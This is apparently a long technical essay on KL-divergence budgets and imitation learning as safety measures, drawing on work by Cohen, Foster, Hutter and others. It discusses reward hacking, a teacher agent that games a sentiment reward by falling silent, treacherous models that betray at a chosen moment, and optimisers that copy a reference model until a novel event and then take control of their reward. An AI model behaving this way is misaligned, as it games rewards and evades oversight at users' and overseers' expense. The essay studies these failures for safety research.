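No simple rule like "sample from the top 1%" gives the best policy, because policies can produce only some combinations of state visits. The best policy may also have to randomise, which an ordinary optimal policy never needs to do. But if the states, rewards and transition probabilities are known, a computer can find the best policy in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

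The constraint covers harm that occurs in a particular state, and the designer does not have to assign a share of that harm to each step. If the state records how many days in a row the assistant has held payments, then under a limiting ratio of 2 the firm can be without deliveries on at most about one day in 4,800. To stay within that limit, an assistant that held payments with the same probability every day would have to keep that probability below 43%.

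A limit on state visits must still allow the policy to improve. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested this in four small grid worlds with flawed rewards. For each, it compared a safe policy, a policy that exploited the flaw, and a policy trained on the true reward (the wanted policy). In many cases, no weight on the divergence penalty ranked the wanted policy first. Suppose the safe policy scores 10 on the flawed reward, the exploit scores 30 and the wanted policy scores 14, and that the exploit and the wanted policy have divergences of 5 and 2 from the safe one. The weight must be below 2 for the wanted policy to beat the safe one, but above 5.3 for it to beat the exploit.

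### Harm located in a history

Visit frequencies leave out the order of events. Suppose the human leaves the inbox unread on one working day in ten, scattered over the year. An assistant that reads it for 225 working days and then ignores it for 25 has the same visit frequencies, if the state records only whether the inbox was read that day. The ratio between the assistant's frequencies and the human's is then exactly 1, although ignoring the inbox for 25 working days in a row might lose the firm its clients.

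The stock trader is just as hard to detect this way. If the state records only the last trade and the hostile program contains as many 1s as 0s, the trader spends half its time in each state, as the coin does, so even a state-visit budget of zero would permit it.

If the state includes a memory of past actions, harm that depends on the history can be detected from the current state. Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor keeps a summary of the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful kind of tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone. The first two never go down, so an agent that has read a password remains in a higher-risk state when it later sends an email. The summary has only 60 possible values, so tracking it takes little computation, but it works only for patterns the designer anticipated. It would not distinguish the hostile program from any other series of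 trades. A state that recorded the whole file would distinguish them, but it would need 2^1,000,000 values by the last trade, and the constraint would again be the strict one on whole trajectories.

### What the budget should cover

Researchers in data privacy face a similar choice. *Data Analytics with Differential Privacy* (2023) uses the example of a website where people check their own symptoms during an epidemic. Event-level privacy hides any single visit, and user-level privacy hides all of a person's visits. An intermediate kind, w-event privacy, hides any sequence of visits within a window of w time steps. A divergence budget can likewise cover one action, one episode (a complete task, after which the count restarts) or the system's whole lifetime.

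A budget per action is the easiest to apply, but it doesn't prevent harm that depends on a pattern across many actions. Repairing individual steps during training does not solve this. Li and colleagues note that dropping the offending tokens from a training update leaves the two policies as far apart as before, so they exclude the entire response instead.

The average divergence per token can also be misleading. Cohen and colleagues lengthened the conversations in their teacher experiment while keeping the total budget fixed, which lowered the divergence per token, but the agent did not become more like the original model. With a budget of 10 nats, empty replies made up about the same share of the conversation as before, and with 20 nats their share rose. The researchers advise developers to think in terms of total divergence.

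A per-episode budget covers patterns within a task, such as changing a supplier's details and then paying that supplier, but not patterns spread over several tasks. The firm's assistant completes 2,500 tasks a year. If it may double the human demonstrator's probability of a sequence of actions in each task, it can make a particular year-long sequence more than 10^752 times as probable as the demonstrator would. At one bit per task, a single assistant would need 400 years to write out a million-bit program, but a thousand copies could do it in under five months. Erasing the assistant's memory between tasks would make this harder, though each copy might still be able to work out which bit comes next from the date on an email.

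A lifetime budget covers all of these patterns if it applies to every copy of the system combined. With a total ratio of 1,024, the stock trader could choose ten of its million trades, leaving the rest to the coin. Its chance of spelling out a particular 100-bit program would be below one in 10^27. But the same limit applies to useful patterns, so a trader with ten free choices in two years would earn hardly more than one that always followed the coin.

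A lifetime total also lets the system spend everything on one afternoon's decision, so a designer might add a separate limit on each action.

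## Learners whose total divergence grows more slowly than the horizon

If a learner's divergence is the same at every step, the total grows in proportion to the horizon. The total grows more slowly if the divergence per step shrinks over time. For example, a learner whose divergence at step t is 1/t² nats never accumulates more than 1.65 nats. Researchers have proved bounds that grow more slowly than the horizon for a learner that averages over many models of the demonstrator, for one that fits whole recorded runs, and for one that asks the demonstrator when its models make different predictions. These proofs all assume that one of the learner's candidate models matches the demonstrator exactly.

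### A Bayesian imitator

Suppose a learner starts with a list of candidate policies for the human and gives each a positive weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The human's true policy is on the list with weight w. The learner watches the human and predicts each action with the weighted average of the candidates' predictions. After each action it applies Bayes' rule, which multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that candidate gave to the action and then rescales the weights.

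The probability that this mixture gives to a whole trajectory x is the weighted sum of the candidates' probabilities for x. No term in the sum is negative, so dropping all but the true policy's term gives

mixture(x) ≥ w × human(x).

The log-ratio ln[human(x)/mixture(x)] is therefore at most ln(1/w) for every trajectory. Averaging over the trajectories that the human produces gives

KL(human‖mixture) ≤ ln(1/w).

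*On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) sets out this argument, which does not depend on the horizon. By the chain rule, the left side is the sum of the forward KL divergences at each step. If the true policy starts with a weight of one in a million, that sum is at most 13.8 nats, whether the learner observes a hundred steps or a hundred million.

The bound applies to an average over runs, but runs that far exceed it are rare. Hutter cites a result that the squared Hellinger distances at each step add up to more than ln(1/w) + c with probability at most e^(−c/2). *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) proves high-probability bounds for KL divergence itself.

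A list cannot include every value of a continuous quantity, such as the human's exact probability of paying an invoice immediately. For smooth families of policies with d adjustable parameters, Hutter gives a total divergence that grows roughly as (d/2) ln T. Suppose the human pays immediately with probability 0.10 and the learner initially treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The formula gives a total of about 3.7 nats after a thousand invoices and 7.2 nats after a million. Each additional parameter adds about 1.15 nats for every tenfold increase in the horizon.

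### Why the Bayesian bound is in the weaker direction

So far the learner has only watched. Once it acts, the inequality above guarantees that it keeps at least a fraction w of the probability of everything the human might do, but it can add behaviour of its own. Putting K = ln(1/w) into the forward KL limit for a rare event gives

p ≤ 1 − e^(−K) = 1 − w.

With w at one in a million, the imitator could cause the disaster with a probability of 99.9999%.

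An imitator can reach this limit. Suppose it starts acting without any demonstrations and updates on its own actions as if the human had chosen them. Its trajectories then have the same distribution as if it had picked one candidate at random, according to the initial weights, and followed it for the whole run. If every wrong candidate empties the client accounts, the disaster has probability 1 − w.

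Demonstrations help by reducing the weight of wrong candidates, but only those that mispredict something the human does in them. Suppose a candidate acts like the human on ordinary days but steals the money on the first day the bank's security fails. It will keep its weight until the human has worked through such a day.

### Networks that only approximate the mixture

Training a network on log-loss over data from many people pushes it towards the Bayesian mixture, but a real network will not reach it. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, ask what happens when a network's expected log-loss is g bits above the ideal. For a demonstrator with weight w, they prove that the total forward KL is at most

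1.58 × [log₂(1/w) + g/w] bits.

If w is one in a million and g is only 0.01 bits, the first term in the brackets is 20 bits and the second is 10,000 bits.

They also show that the second term is unavoidable in the worst case. Suppose a demonstrator always produces a history whose probability under the mixture is only about w, and the network's next 10,000 predictions after that history are replaced with coin tosses. The average log-loss over all demonstrators rises by at most 10,000 × w, or 0.01 bits, because hardly anyone else produces that history, but all 10,000 predictions are useless for this demonstrator.

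The extra squared prediction error, averaged over demonstrators in proportion to their weights, is only of order g. A network can therefore predict people in general very well and still predict one unusual bookkeeper badly. Li and Teng conclude that fine-tuning and targeted data can protect cases that are rare in the training data, since raising w shrinks the g/w term.

### Fitting whole runs with log-loss

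Behaviour cloning trains an imitator on recorded runs alone. With N candidate policies and n recorded runs, the whole-trajectory guarantee given earlier is H² ≤ 2 ln(N/δ)/n with probability at least 1 − δ. This bound does not depend on the horizon either. Foster and colleagues use H² to bound the expected loss in performance, assuming that the total reward for a run always lies between 0 and R. For a deterministic demonstrator, who always does the same thing after the same history, the expected loss is at most 4R × H².

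The proof relies on a deterministic demonstrator giving zero probability to every run in which the imitator departs from its policy even once. The full probability of those runs therefore counts towards H², so a small H² means that few of the imitator's runs contain any departure. By the coupling argument, the chance of at least one departure is the same whether the imitator or the demonstrator is acting. This avoids the extra factor of T in the quadratic cost bound.

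For a demonstrator who acts partly at random, the main term in the loss is

√(6σ² × H²).

Here σ² measures how much the demonstrator's random choices change the expected reward, and it never exceeds R². Because H² is now inside a square root, the loss falls much more slowly as the firm collects data. If ln(N/δ) is 100 and the firm will accept a loss of 1% of R, it needs about 80,000 recorded runs of a deterministic demonstrator. When σ equals R, the main term alone requires 12 million runs.

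A single departure is enough to tell two deterministic policies apart, but telling a 10% habit from an 11% habit takes many observations. Foster and colleagues prove that no method avoids the slower rate in general, even if the learner can question the demonstrator. The faster rate returns when the random choices don't affect the reward. For example, σ² is zero for a human who answers some letters by email and others by phone with equally good results.

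The guarantee is independent of the horizon only if R and N are too. If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, then R = T, and the loss grows in proportion to the horizon even for a deterministic demonstrator. ln N stays fixed if the learner uses one network with the same parameters at every step, but grows in proportion to T if it fits a separate policy for each step.

The number n also counts whole runs. If a run is a year of office work, a million runs require a million years of human work. The guarantee does not get worse as runs get longer, but the firm still needs the same number of runs, each of them longer.

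In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that lengthening the horizon hardly changed the loss once they had rescaled the rewards. In a task of closing brackets in the right order, the loss grew with length. They attribute this growth to the expert's policy, which must be more complex for longer strings and so requires a larger class of candidate policies. Each imitator had the same network architecture as its expert, so it could always represent the expert's policy.

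### When the demonstrator makes slips

A firm may want its assistant to do what the human meant to do, without copying the human's recorded slips. In June 2026, Sriraman and colleagues modelled this with an expert who, at each step, follows a clean policy with probability 1 − η and otherwise does something else. If the learner has only recorded runs to learn from, the number of runs it needs to match the clean policy grows in proportion to (1 − η)^−(T+2). The table gives this factor for a 1% chance of a slip at each step.

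| Steps in a run | Factor in the number of runs |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 24,000 |
| 10,000 | 4.5 × 10⁴³ |

Exponential growth is provably unavoidable in the worst case, even if the clean policy is deterministic and the learner knows exactly how the slips arise. Runs without a slip may be the only ones that show what the clean expert would do late in a task, and these runs become extremely rare as the horizon grows.

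The learner can avoid this by choosing its own actions and asking the noisy expert what to do in each situation it reaches, as in DAgger. The learner's action then determines the next situation, so a slip in the expert's answer does not change it. The number of runs needed grows at most as T² if the process that produces the slips is known. Even if that process is unknown, the number need not depend on T, provided the clean policy is deterministic and the slips are neither too frequent nor too concentrated on one action.

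Sriraman and colleagues tested this by training small transformers to add 31 numbers modulo 7. At each token, the expert had a 20% chance of switching to random output for the rest of the answer. Behaviour cloning and standard on-policy distillation learned nothing from more than a million interactions with this expert. The new method reached perfect accuracy. Its main difference from standard distillation is that the student writes its most probable token at each position instead of sampling one.

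They also tried grade-school mathematics problems with a teacher whose sampling was so random that it solved none of them. Only the version of the new method that minimised reverse KL enabled the student to solve any.

These results do not weaken the log-loss guarantee for an assistant that copies the human's actual behavior, including slips at roughly the human's rate. The exponential penalty arises when the assistant must instead learn a policy that makes fewer slips and that nobody has recorded.

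### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* bounds reverse KL, the direction that rules out additions to the human's behaviour. Cohen and colleagues consider an imitator that starts without any demonstrations, in an environment that never restarts. It keeps a weighted list of candidate policies, as the Bayesian learner does, but updates the weights only on actions that the human chose. At each step it does the following:

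1. It ranks the candidates by weight and counts one as credible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that candidate and all those ranked above it.
2. It gives each action the lowest probability that any credible candidate gives it.
3. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, θ, it asks the human to choose the action.

Suppose two candidates are credible when an invoice arrives, and the first is correct.

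| | Pay at once | Hold for review |
|---|---|---|
| First candidate (the human's true policy) | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Second candidate | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Imitator, acting alone | 0.10 | 0.80 |

The imitator asks the human with the remaining probability of 0.10. Counting the human's answers, it pays immediately with probability 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.11.

As long as the human's true policy is among the credible ones, the lowest probability any of them assigns to an action can't exceed the human's own. With probability θ, the learner asks the human to act, which adds θ times the human's probability. So no action is more than 1 + θ times as likely as it would be under the human.

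A smaller α makes the imitator more cautious. It keeps more candidates credible, so it asks more often but is less likely to discard the true policy. The true policy stops being credible only if the reciprocal of its weight climbs from 1/w to 1/α. That reciprocal never rises on average, so the probability that this ever happens is at most the ratio of the two values, α/w.

Each question also provides evidence about the disagreement that prompted it, so disagreements become less common. With A possible actions, Cohen and colleagues prove that the expected sum of θ³ over the imitator's whole lifetime is at most

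s = A × (24/w + 12) / α³.

The limit on reverse KL follows from this. A step's log-ratio is at most ln(1 + θ), which is at most θ, so the total reverse KL is at most the expected number of questions. By Hölder's inequality, T numbers whose cubes add up to s can themselves add up to at most s^(1/3) × T^(2/3). After a correction for the chance of losing the true policy, the limit is

reverse KL ≤ s^(1/3) × T^(2/3) / (1 − α/w)² + ln[1/(1 − α/w)].

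The average divergence per step therefore falls towards zero as the run gets longer. This result requires both the human and the environment to be fair. When asked, the human must choose as they would have if they had been doing the job all along, which may be difficult if the imitator seldom consults them.

### The travel agency

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. For each request, the agent specifies four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. Clients like variety, so the agent says yes with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client and the feature. This makes twelve probabilities with three options each, or 531,441 candidate policies. A client quits if the recommendations they have received become over a hundred times more likely under some other set of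 probabilities than under the one they want.

In 20 simulations of 32,768 steps each, with α at 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked the human an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit. About 12,300 steps in a typical run contain a request, so the human handled roughly 4% of the requests. After 1,000 steps of one run, the credible candidates' probabilities for one combination of features for the second client still ranged from 0.11 to 0.44, and the imitator used 0.11.

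The theorem's limit is far looser than this. If all the candidates start with equal weight, the formula for s limits the sum of cubed question probabilities to about 2 × 10⁵⁰. In these runs the sum cannot exceed 32,768 anyway, because each probability is at most 1.

Even the observed number of questions would not give a useful safety guarantee by this route. It only bounds the reverse KL at 487 nats, and a bound of 20.7 nats or more gives no protection against a one-in-a-billion disaster. The true divergence is probably much lower. For the invoice above, the proof allows for 0.1 nats because θ is 0.1, but the actual reverse KL is about 0.0005 nats.

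### How unlikely a disaster has to be

The paper's last theorem shows that an event that is unlikely enough under the human is also unlikely under the imitator. Let q again be the probability that the human causes the disaster, and let p be the probability that the imitator causes it while the true policy stays credible throughout.

The proof has to allow for the possibility that the imitator asks far more questions than usual in exactly those runs that end in disaster. If those runs have total probability p, their average sum of θ³ could be as high as s/p. Multiplying the factors of 1 + θ over T steps then leads to

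p ≤ q × exp[T^(2/3) × (s/p)^(1/3)].

In an easy case with two actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.001, s is 2 × 2,412 × 10⁹, or 4.824 × 10¹², and its cube root is 16,897. For a single step, setting p = 1 gives q = e^(−16,897), so the theorem gives no limit below 100% unless the human's probability of the disaster is less than about one in 10^7,338. To guarantee that the imitator's probability is at most 1%, q would have to be about e^(−78,400).

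A much simpler argument gives a better limit here. Since θ is at most 1, no action becomes more than twice as likely at any step, so p is at most 2^T × q. The table compares how small q must be for each argument to give any limit.

| Steps | From the theorem | From doubling at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^−7,338 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 10^−158,000 | 10^−30 |
| 10,000 | 10^−3,400,000 | 10^−3,010 |

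The theorem gives a tighter limit than the doubling argument only after about 14 trillion steps, but after 30 steps the doubling argument no longer limits the probability of a one-in-a-billion disaster.

These figures also leave out the chance that the true policy stops being credible, which can be as high as α/w, or 10% here. Reducing that chance to one in a billion would require an α of 10⁻¹¹, which would lower the single-step threshold to about e^(−1,700,000,000,000). Letting the human act first can raise w, but with α at 0.001 the threshold would still be about e^(−4,160) even if w were almost 1.

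The theorem therefore proves only that an imitator can start out ignorant, learn in a world that never restarts and eventually work mostly alone, while events that are unlikely enough under the human stay unlikely. It does not give a figure that a firm could use. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on α³ unfortunate and do not know whether it can be improved.

### How many questions the imitator might need

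Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, questioned the dependence on w in the discussion of Michael Cohen's forum post about the paper, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021). Suppose there are N equally weighted candidates, so that w = 1/N, and N decisions that could each be catastrophic. On every decision, exactly one candidate disagrees with the rest. The one that disagrees is usually wrong, but on one decision it is the true model, and following the others would be catastrophic. The learner cannot tell which decision that is, so it has to ask every time. It then asks N questions, or 1/w, instead of something like ln(1/w).

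Cohen accepted the example but thought it unrealistic. Most wrong models of a person make mistakes early and often, so a few observations should eliminate a large share of them. The remaining models would include treacherous ones, which predict the human perfectly until a moment when a false prediction does the most damage. Cohen argued that the number of questions would then depend on the ratio of these models' weight to that of the true model.

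Vanessa Kosoy sketched an algorithm with this property for deterministic humans and two possible actions. Suppose the dangerous models start with a combined weight of at most m. The learner acts only if the models predicting one action outweigh those predicting the other by more than m, or if no remaining model predicts the other action. In the first case the dangerous models cannot have changed which action was chosen, and in the second the true model must predict the chosen action. Kosoy estimated that the number of questions would be on the order of ln(1/m) + m/w.

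The disagreement is then about the size of m/w. If a prior halves a model's weight for each extra bit in its description, and the true model needs 100 bits more than a treacherous one, the ratio is about 10³⁰. Christiano would not find a 100-bit difference surprising for models a trillion bits long. Cohen expected the true model to be simpler, since a treacherous model must compute both what the human would do and when to betray. Christiano answered that a program that computes something indirectly can be shorter than one that contains it explicitly. I don't think either argument settles the matter, because nobody has measured the description lengths.

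### If the true demonstrator is not among the models

No list of models that a firm could write down is likely to contain an exact copy of its bookkeeper. For the Bayesian learner, the consequences are easy to calculate. Keep the term for the closest candidate, with weight v, instead of the missing true policy. The same few lines then give

KL(human‖mixture) ≤ ln(1/v) + KL(human‖closest candidate).

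If the closest candidate diverges from the human by 0.0001 nats at every step, the second term grows linearly. If v is one in a million, the limit is 14.8 nats after 10,000 steps and 114 nats after a million steps.

For behaviour cloning, Foster and colleagues prove a version of the horizon-free guarantee for deterministic demonstrators that adds a term for the mismatch, measured as a chi-squared divergence between whole trajectories. But a chi-squared divergence of 0.0001 per step can compound to 1.7 over 10,000 steps and about 22,000 over 100,000. The guarantee then depends on the horizon again, because the mismatch term grows with it.

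The imitator that asks questions may fail without warning. If its credible models all agree on an action the human would never take, it will take that action without asking. Cohen and colleagues name the assumption meant to rule this out, along with the choice of α, as the main weaknesses of their results. They think it plausible that the imitator would rarely cause certain bad events if the best available model rarely does, but they have not proved this.

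In theory, a learner can satisfy the assumption by including every program that runs fast enough and giving less weight to longer programs. This makes w extremely small. Christiano guessed that w might be below 2^(−10¹⁴), which would make ln(1/w) more than 69 trillion nats. A learner with a constant error of 0.0001 nats per step would take about 7 × 10¹⁷ steps to accumulate that much.

Demonstrations can raise the weight of the true policy quickly. If half of the remaining weight is on models that confidently mispredict the next action, one observation nearly doubles the true policy's weight. The weight rises much more slowly when each wrong model differs from the human in only one rare situation.

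Current networks also do not keep an explicit list of weighted candidates. Christiano compared training a network to searching for the single most probable model, and noted that running many models at once could greatly increase the computation needed for each prediction. Another participant in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* thought most of the danger comes from the ways ordinary training departs from Bayesian updating, which these theorems do not cover.

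## When the budget is measured against a learned model of the demonstrator

Nobody can directly observe how likely a human is to take each possible action, so developers train a reference model to imitate people and measure the assistant's divergence from that model. A budget on this divergence limits how far the assistant can move from the reference model, but the reference model may differ from the human.

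### Why log-loss does not reveal the divergence

Let P(x) be the human's probability for action x after some history, and Q(x) the reference model's. The model's average log-loss on the human's actions splits into two parts:

−Σ P(x) ln Q(x) = −Σ P(x) ln P(x) + Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)].

The right-hand side is the human's entropy plus the forward KL. In the invoice example, the human's entropy is 0.325 nats and the forward KL is 0.037, so the log-loss is 0.362.

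The firm can measure the log-loss of 0.362 from its records, but to work out the divergence of 0.037 it also needs the entropy of the human's choices. If the same history came up thousands of times, the firm could estimate that entropy by counting how often the human pays at once. Real histories almost never repeat, so the firm usually sees only one choice for each. Without knowing the entropy, it can't rule out that the 0.362 came from a perfect copy of a slightly less predictable human.

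Over a long horizon, even a small error in the entropy estimate leaves the forward KL too uncertain to give a useful limit on the probability of disaster. Suppose the log-loss is 2 nats per token and a researcher knows the entropy to within 1%. The forward KL is then uncertain by about 0.02 nats per token, or 200 nats over 10,000 tokens. Even 5 nats of forward KL would allow a disaster with a probability above 99%.

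A better model can show that an older one was worse than it seemed. If a new model's average log-loss is lower by 0.01 nats per token, the old model's forward KL was at least 0.01 nats per token. This comparison gives only a lower bound, because the new model may also be far from the human.

### Why small divergences can hide a large one

Distances on a map obey the triangle inequality: if two towns are each within a mile of a third, they are within two miles of each other. KL divergence has no such rule, as Cohen and colleagues show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* with a two-line counterexample. For any ε between 0 and 1, suppose that

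- the human never empties the client accounts;
- the reference model and the assistant both empty them with probability ε/2.

The assistant is identical to the reference model, so its reverse KL from that model is zero. The forward KL from the human to the reference model is −ln(1 − ε/2), which is less than ε. But the assistant's reverse KL from the human is infinite.

Writing A, R and H for the probabilities that the assistant, the reference model and the human give to a run, we have

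KL(A‖H) = KL(A‖R) + Σ A(x) ln [R(x) / H(x)].

The last sum is how much the reference model overestimates the human's probability of doing what the assistant does, on a log scale, averaged over the assistant's behaviour. Log-loss training corrects the reference model on what the human does, so it has little effect on this sum. Training the assistant for reward can make the sum much larger by favouring high-scoring runs whose probability the reference model overestimates.

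The sum matters even when every divergence is finite. Suppose the human would steal the money with probability one in a billion and the reference model with probability one in ten thousand. This error adds only about 0.0001 nats to the forward KL. An optimiser allowed to diverge from the reference model by 1 nat can then steal with probability up to 15.5%, compared with 5.9% if the same budget were measured from the human. At 15.5%, its reverse KL from the human is 2.8 nats.

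Max-divergence does obey the triangle inequality. But to use this, the firm would need a limit on the max-divergence between the reference model and the human, and no amount of testing can establish one.

### A cheap switch after a new event

These errors might remain even if the reference model reasoned perfectly from enough data. Cohen and colleagues give a reason to think so in the main theorem of their 2025 paper at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence.

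The reference model is a Bayesian imitator, like the one in the previous section, but its candidates are all the programs that could generate the human's actions. Each extra bit in a program's length halves its starting weight. This idealised method is called Solomonoff induction. After the imitator has observed trusted humans for some time, an optimiser takes over and maximises a utility function U, subject to a limit on its total reverse KL from the imitator over the rest of its lifetime.

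The theorem concerns an event E that has never happened before and is simple, meaning that a short program can recognise it. Once E happens, some policy achieves nearly the highest possible expected utility at a small cost in KL. The proof goes as follows:

1. Take any candidate program and write a twin that behaves identically until E happens, then switches to a near-optimal policy for U.
2. The twin needs Δ extra bits of code, so its starting weight is at least 2^−Δ times the original's.
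3. Until E happens, the twin and the original make the same predictions. The data therefore leave the ratio of their weights unchanged.
4. When E first happens, the twins together have at least 2^−Δ of the total weight, and they all predict the same near-optimal behaviour.
5. The imitator therefore gives every sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the near-optimal policy gives it. The log-ratio is at most Δ bits for every sequence, so the reverse KL is too.

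Step 5 covers every sequence, so it also limits the max-divergence. Replacing the reverse KL budget with a max-divergence budget of Δ bits would therefore not exclude the policy.

The extra code has four parts:

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ) + d.

Here K of an object is the length of the shortest program that computes it, and d covers fixed overheads such as a search procedure and a few if-statements. The search stops when it finds a policy whose expected utility exceeds a target v. To recognise such a policy, the search needs the product of v and ξ, the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far.

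The product v × ξ depends only weakly on the history, and Cohen and colleagues describe the bound as independent of the amount of training data. If a history contains a billion bits of information, ξ is about 2 to the power of minus a billion, but a program can specify a number that small to within 1% using roughly 50 bits, most of them for the exponent.

The optimiser can copy the imitator exactly, which uses none of its budget, until something simple and new happens, and then stop copying. In the office, that event could be the bank's systems failing for the first time. The humans whose work trained the imitator might never have done anything like what the optimiser does next.

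How worrying this is depends on Δ, which nobody has calculated for a realistic system. Suppose it is 1,000 bits, or 693 nats. At 250 tokens per call and 795,000 calls a year, a limit of 0.0001 nats per token would allow the assistant almost 20,000 nats a year, far more than Δ. A lifetime budget of 20 nats would exclude this policy, although there might be harmful policies with less divergence.

The theorem also does not show that near-optimal behaviour is harmful. For that claim, Cohen and colleagues rely on earlier work about agents that maximise reward. If the only way for an agent to secure the highest possible reward forever were to take control of the process that issues it, near-optimal behaviour would include taking control. Adding up rewards takes very little code, so K(U) would be small.

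### Why more data barely helps

As the training data grows, the imitator observes more of the simple events, and those events are no longer new. The simplest event that is still new therefore becomes more complex, so K(E) grows. Cohen and colleagues prove that K(E) grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity.

The proof uses events of the form "step T has arrived". Such an event is about as simple as the number T, and some enormous numbers, such as 10^100, have very short descriptions. Some steps that a system could realistically reach also have short descriptions. Suppose the system will run for only another million steps after a training history of t steps. One of those steps is a multiple of a million, and specifying which multiple takes about log₂(t/1,000,000) bits. A thousand times as much data therefore adds only about 10 bits, or 7 nats, to what the optimiser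 might need.

Cohen and colleagues compare this to a person's life. The simplest thing that happened to you for the first time last month is probably not much harder to describe than the simplest new thing in your second month of life. They also note that self-driving cars still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous data sets.

A real network's errors after a new event could be smaller or larger than a Solomonoff inductor's. But the theorem shows that even a perfect Bayesian learner would have this weakness, so developers cannot assume that better prediction will remove it. An imitator with no evidence about what people do after E should give some probability to many possibilities, and an optimiser can pick the one that scores best.

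### The teacher that stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues ran the teacher experiment described earlier to test whether anything similar happens in practice. In that experiment, the agent earns reward for positive sentiment in a student's replies. The open model Mixtral-8x7B, in its purely predictive form, wrote the student's lines and served as the teacher's reference model. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

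The researchers first tried the usual method, a fixed KL penalty per token. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the reward outweighed the penalty. When they raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the agent learned nothing. So they built a network that could not exceed a total budget and that set, at each token, the fraction of the remaining budget to use.

Three agents were trained with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10 nats. One of the 10-nat agents was discarded because it earned much less reward. The 20-nat agents established silence early and also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. The 10-nat agents could not guarantee empty replies, but they used almost their whole budget trying and partly succeeded.

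GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 20-nat agents | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| Base model against 10-nat agents | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| 10-nat against 20-nat agents | 10-nat agents, 82.3% | 10-nat agents, 85.7% |

More optimisation made the teacher worse and simpler. GPT-3.5-turbo is a weak judge by current standards, but few people would dispute that responding to a student with silence is bad teaching.

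The experiment gives only indirect evidence that the agent was further from people than from the reference model. An agent with a budget of 10 nats can always do something that the reference model does in one of every e^10 (about 22,000) conversations. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data has a teacher who repeatedly does not respond to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent's reverse KL from the source of the data was above 10 nats. This is a reasonable guess, but they did not measure it.

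The experiment also does not test every step of the theory. Silence used little of the divergence budget because it is a simple pattern, and it probably earned close to the highest reward available. But according to the theory, near-optimal policies are simple because a short program can search for them, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they have not verified this.

### Counting the whole conversation

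The researchers advise counting total KL because of the initial switch to silence. A switch that adds 10 nats averages 0.039 nats per token over 256 tokens but only 0.001 over 10,000, even though the agent is silent for nearly all of those 10,000 tokens. A low average per token may therefore mean only that the conversation continued long after the switch.

The longer conversations in the follow-up test had 512 tokens. An agent with 20 nats for 512 tokens was silent more often than one with 10 nats for 256 tokens, although both had the same average budget per token.

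Once the conversation has gone quiet, the reference model itself predicts more silence, so further silence uses up little of the divergence budget. Longer conversations therefore don't dilute the difference. They would if each odd reply used up its own part of the budget, because the same number of odd replies would then be spread among more normal ones.

### A reference model that never exceeds the human

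The budget would also limit divergence from the human if the reference model never gave any action a higher probability than the human does. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* describes an imitator that asks for help and has this property as long as the human's true policy is among its credible candidates.

The proof takes one line. If R(x) ≤ H(x) for every x, then ln[A(x)/R(x)] ≥ ln[A(x)/H(x)]. Averaging over what the assistant does gives

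KL(A‖R) ≥ KL(A‖H).

Any assistant that stays within the budget against this pessimistic reference therefore also stays within it against the human. The guarantee is exactly as strong as a reverse KL budget against the real human. It rules out actions the human would never take, but a budget of 1 nat would still allow up to a 5.9% chance of the one-in-a-billion disaster.

Cohen and colleagues sum up ordinary KL regularisation as "Don't do anything [that you know] I would never do" and the pessimistic version as "Don't do anything I might never do".

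The drawback of this protection is that the reference's probabilities add up to less than 1 when the credible candidates disagree. In the earlier invoice example they were 0.10 for paying at once and 0.80 for holding, a total of 0.90. An assistant that must always choose an action then has a reverse KL of at least ln(1/0.90), or 0.105 nats, per invoice. A budget of 1 nat would cover only nine such invoices, even if the assistant did nothing unusual. If the candidates disagreed completely, the reverse KL would be infinite whatever the assistant did.

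The assistant must therefore be able to refuse. The designer can give unfinished runs a utility of zero, so that the assistant acts whenever the budget permits, and a human can choose the action when the assistant refuses. The assistant becomes less likely to ask for help over time, but the proven limit on the number of requests is far too large to be useful in practice.

The designer also has to choose α, the threshold for treating a candidate as credible. Cohen and colleagues recommend a value a few orders of magnitude below the starting weight of the human's true policy. They acknowledge that programmers will have to estimate this weight, since they wouldn't need imitation learning if they knew the true policy.

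Nobody has built such a reference model for a large language model. The exact version is intractable, and Cohen and colleagues consider how to approximate it an open question. An ensemble of networks might be a start, but where a catastrophe is possible, they hesitate to endorse one without a strong argument that it covers every relevant hypothesis about the human. Networks trained on the same data could all make the same mistake.

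They also accept that avoiding radically inhuman behaviour could limit what a superhuman system achieves. People can often recognise a good result, such as a cure for malaria, even when none of them would have taken the steps that led to it. A pessimistic reference would block many such steps along with the dangerous ones.

### What current training recipes do with the penalty

In a 2024 paper, Cohen and colleagues could describe all cutting-edge language models as regularised towards a purely predictive model. Many published training recipes no longer fit that description, particularly those that use verifiable rewards, where a program checks the model's answers.

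*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented model, calls removing the KL term common practice and says that doing so allows less restricted updates without leading to over-optimisation or unstable training. *GLM-5* (2026) reports removing the term from the reasoning stage to speed up improvement. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) reports removing it because the two available GPUs did not have enough memory to hold both the model and its reference model.

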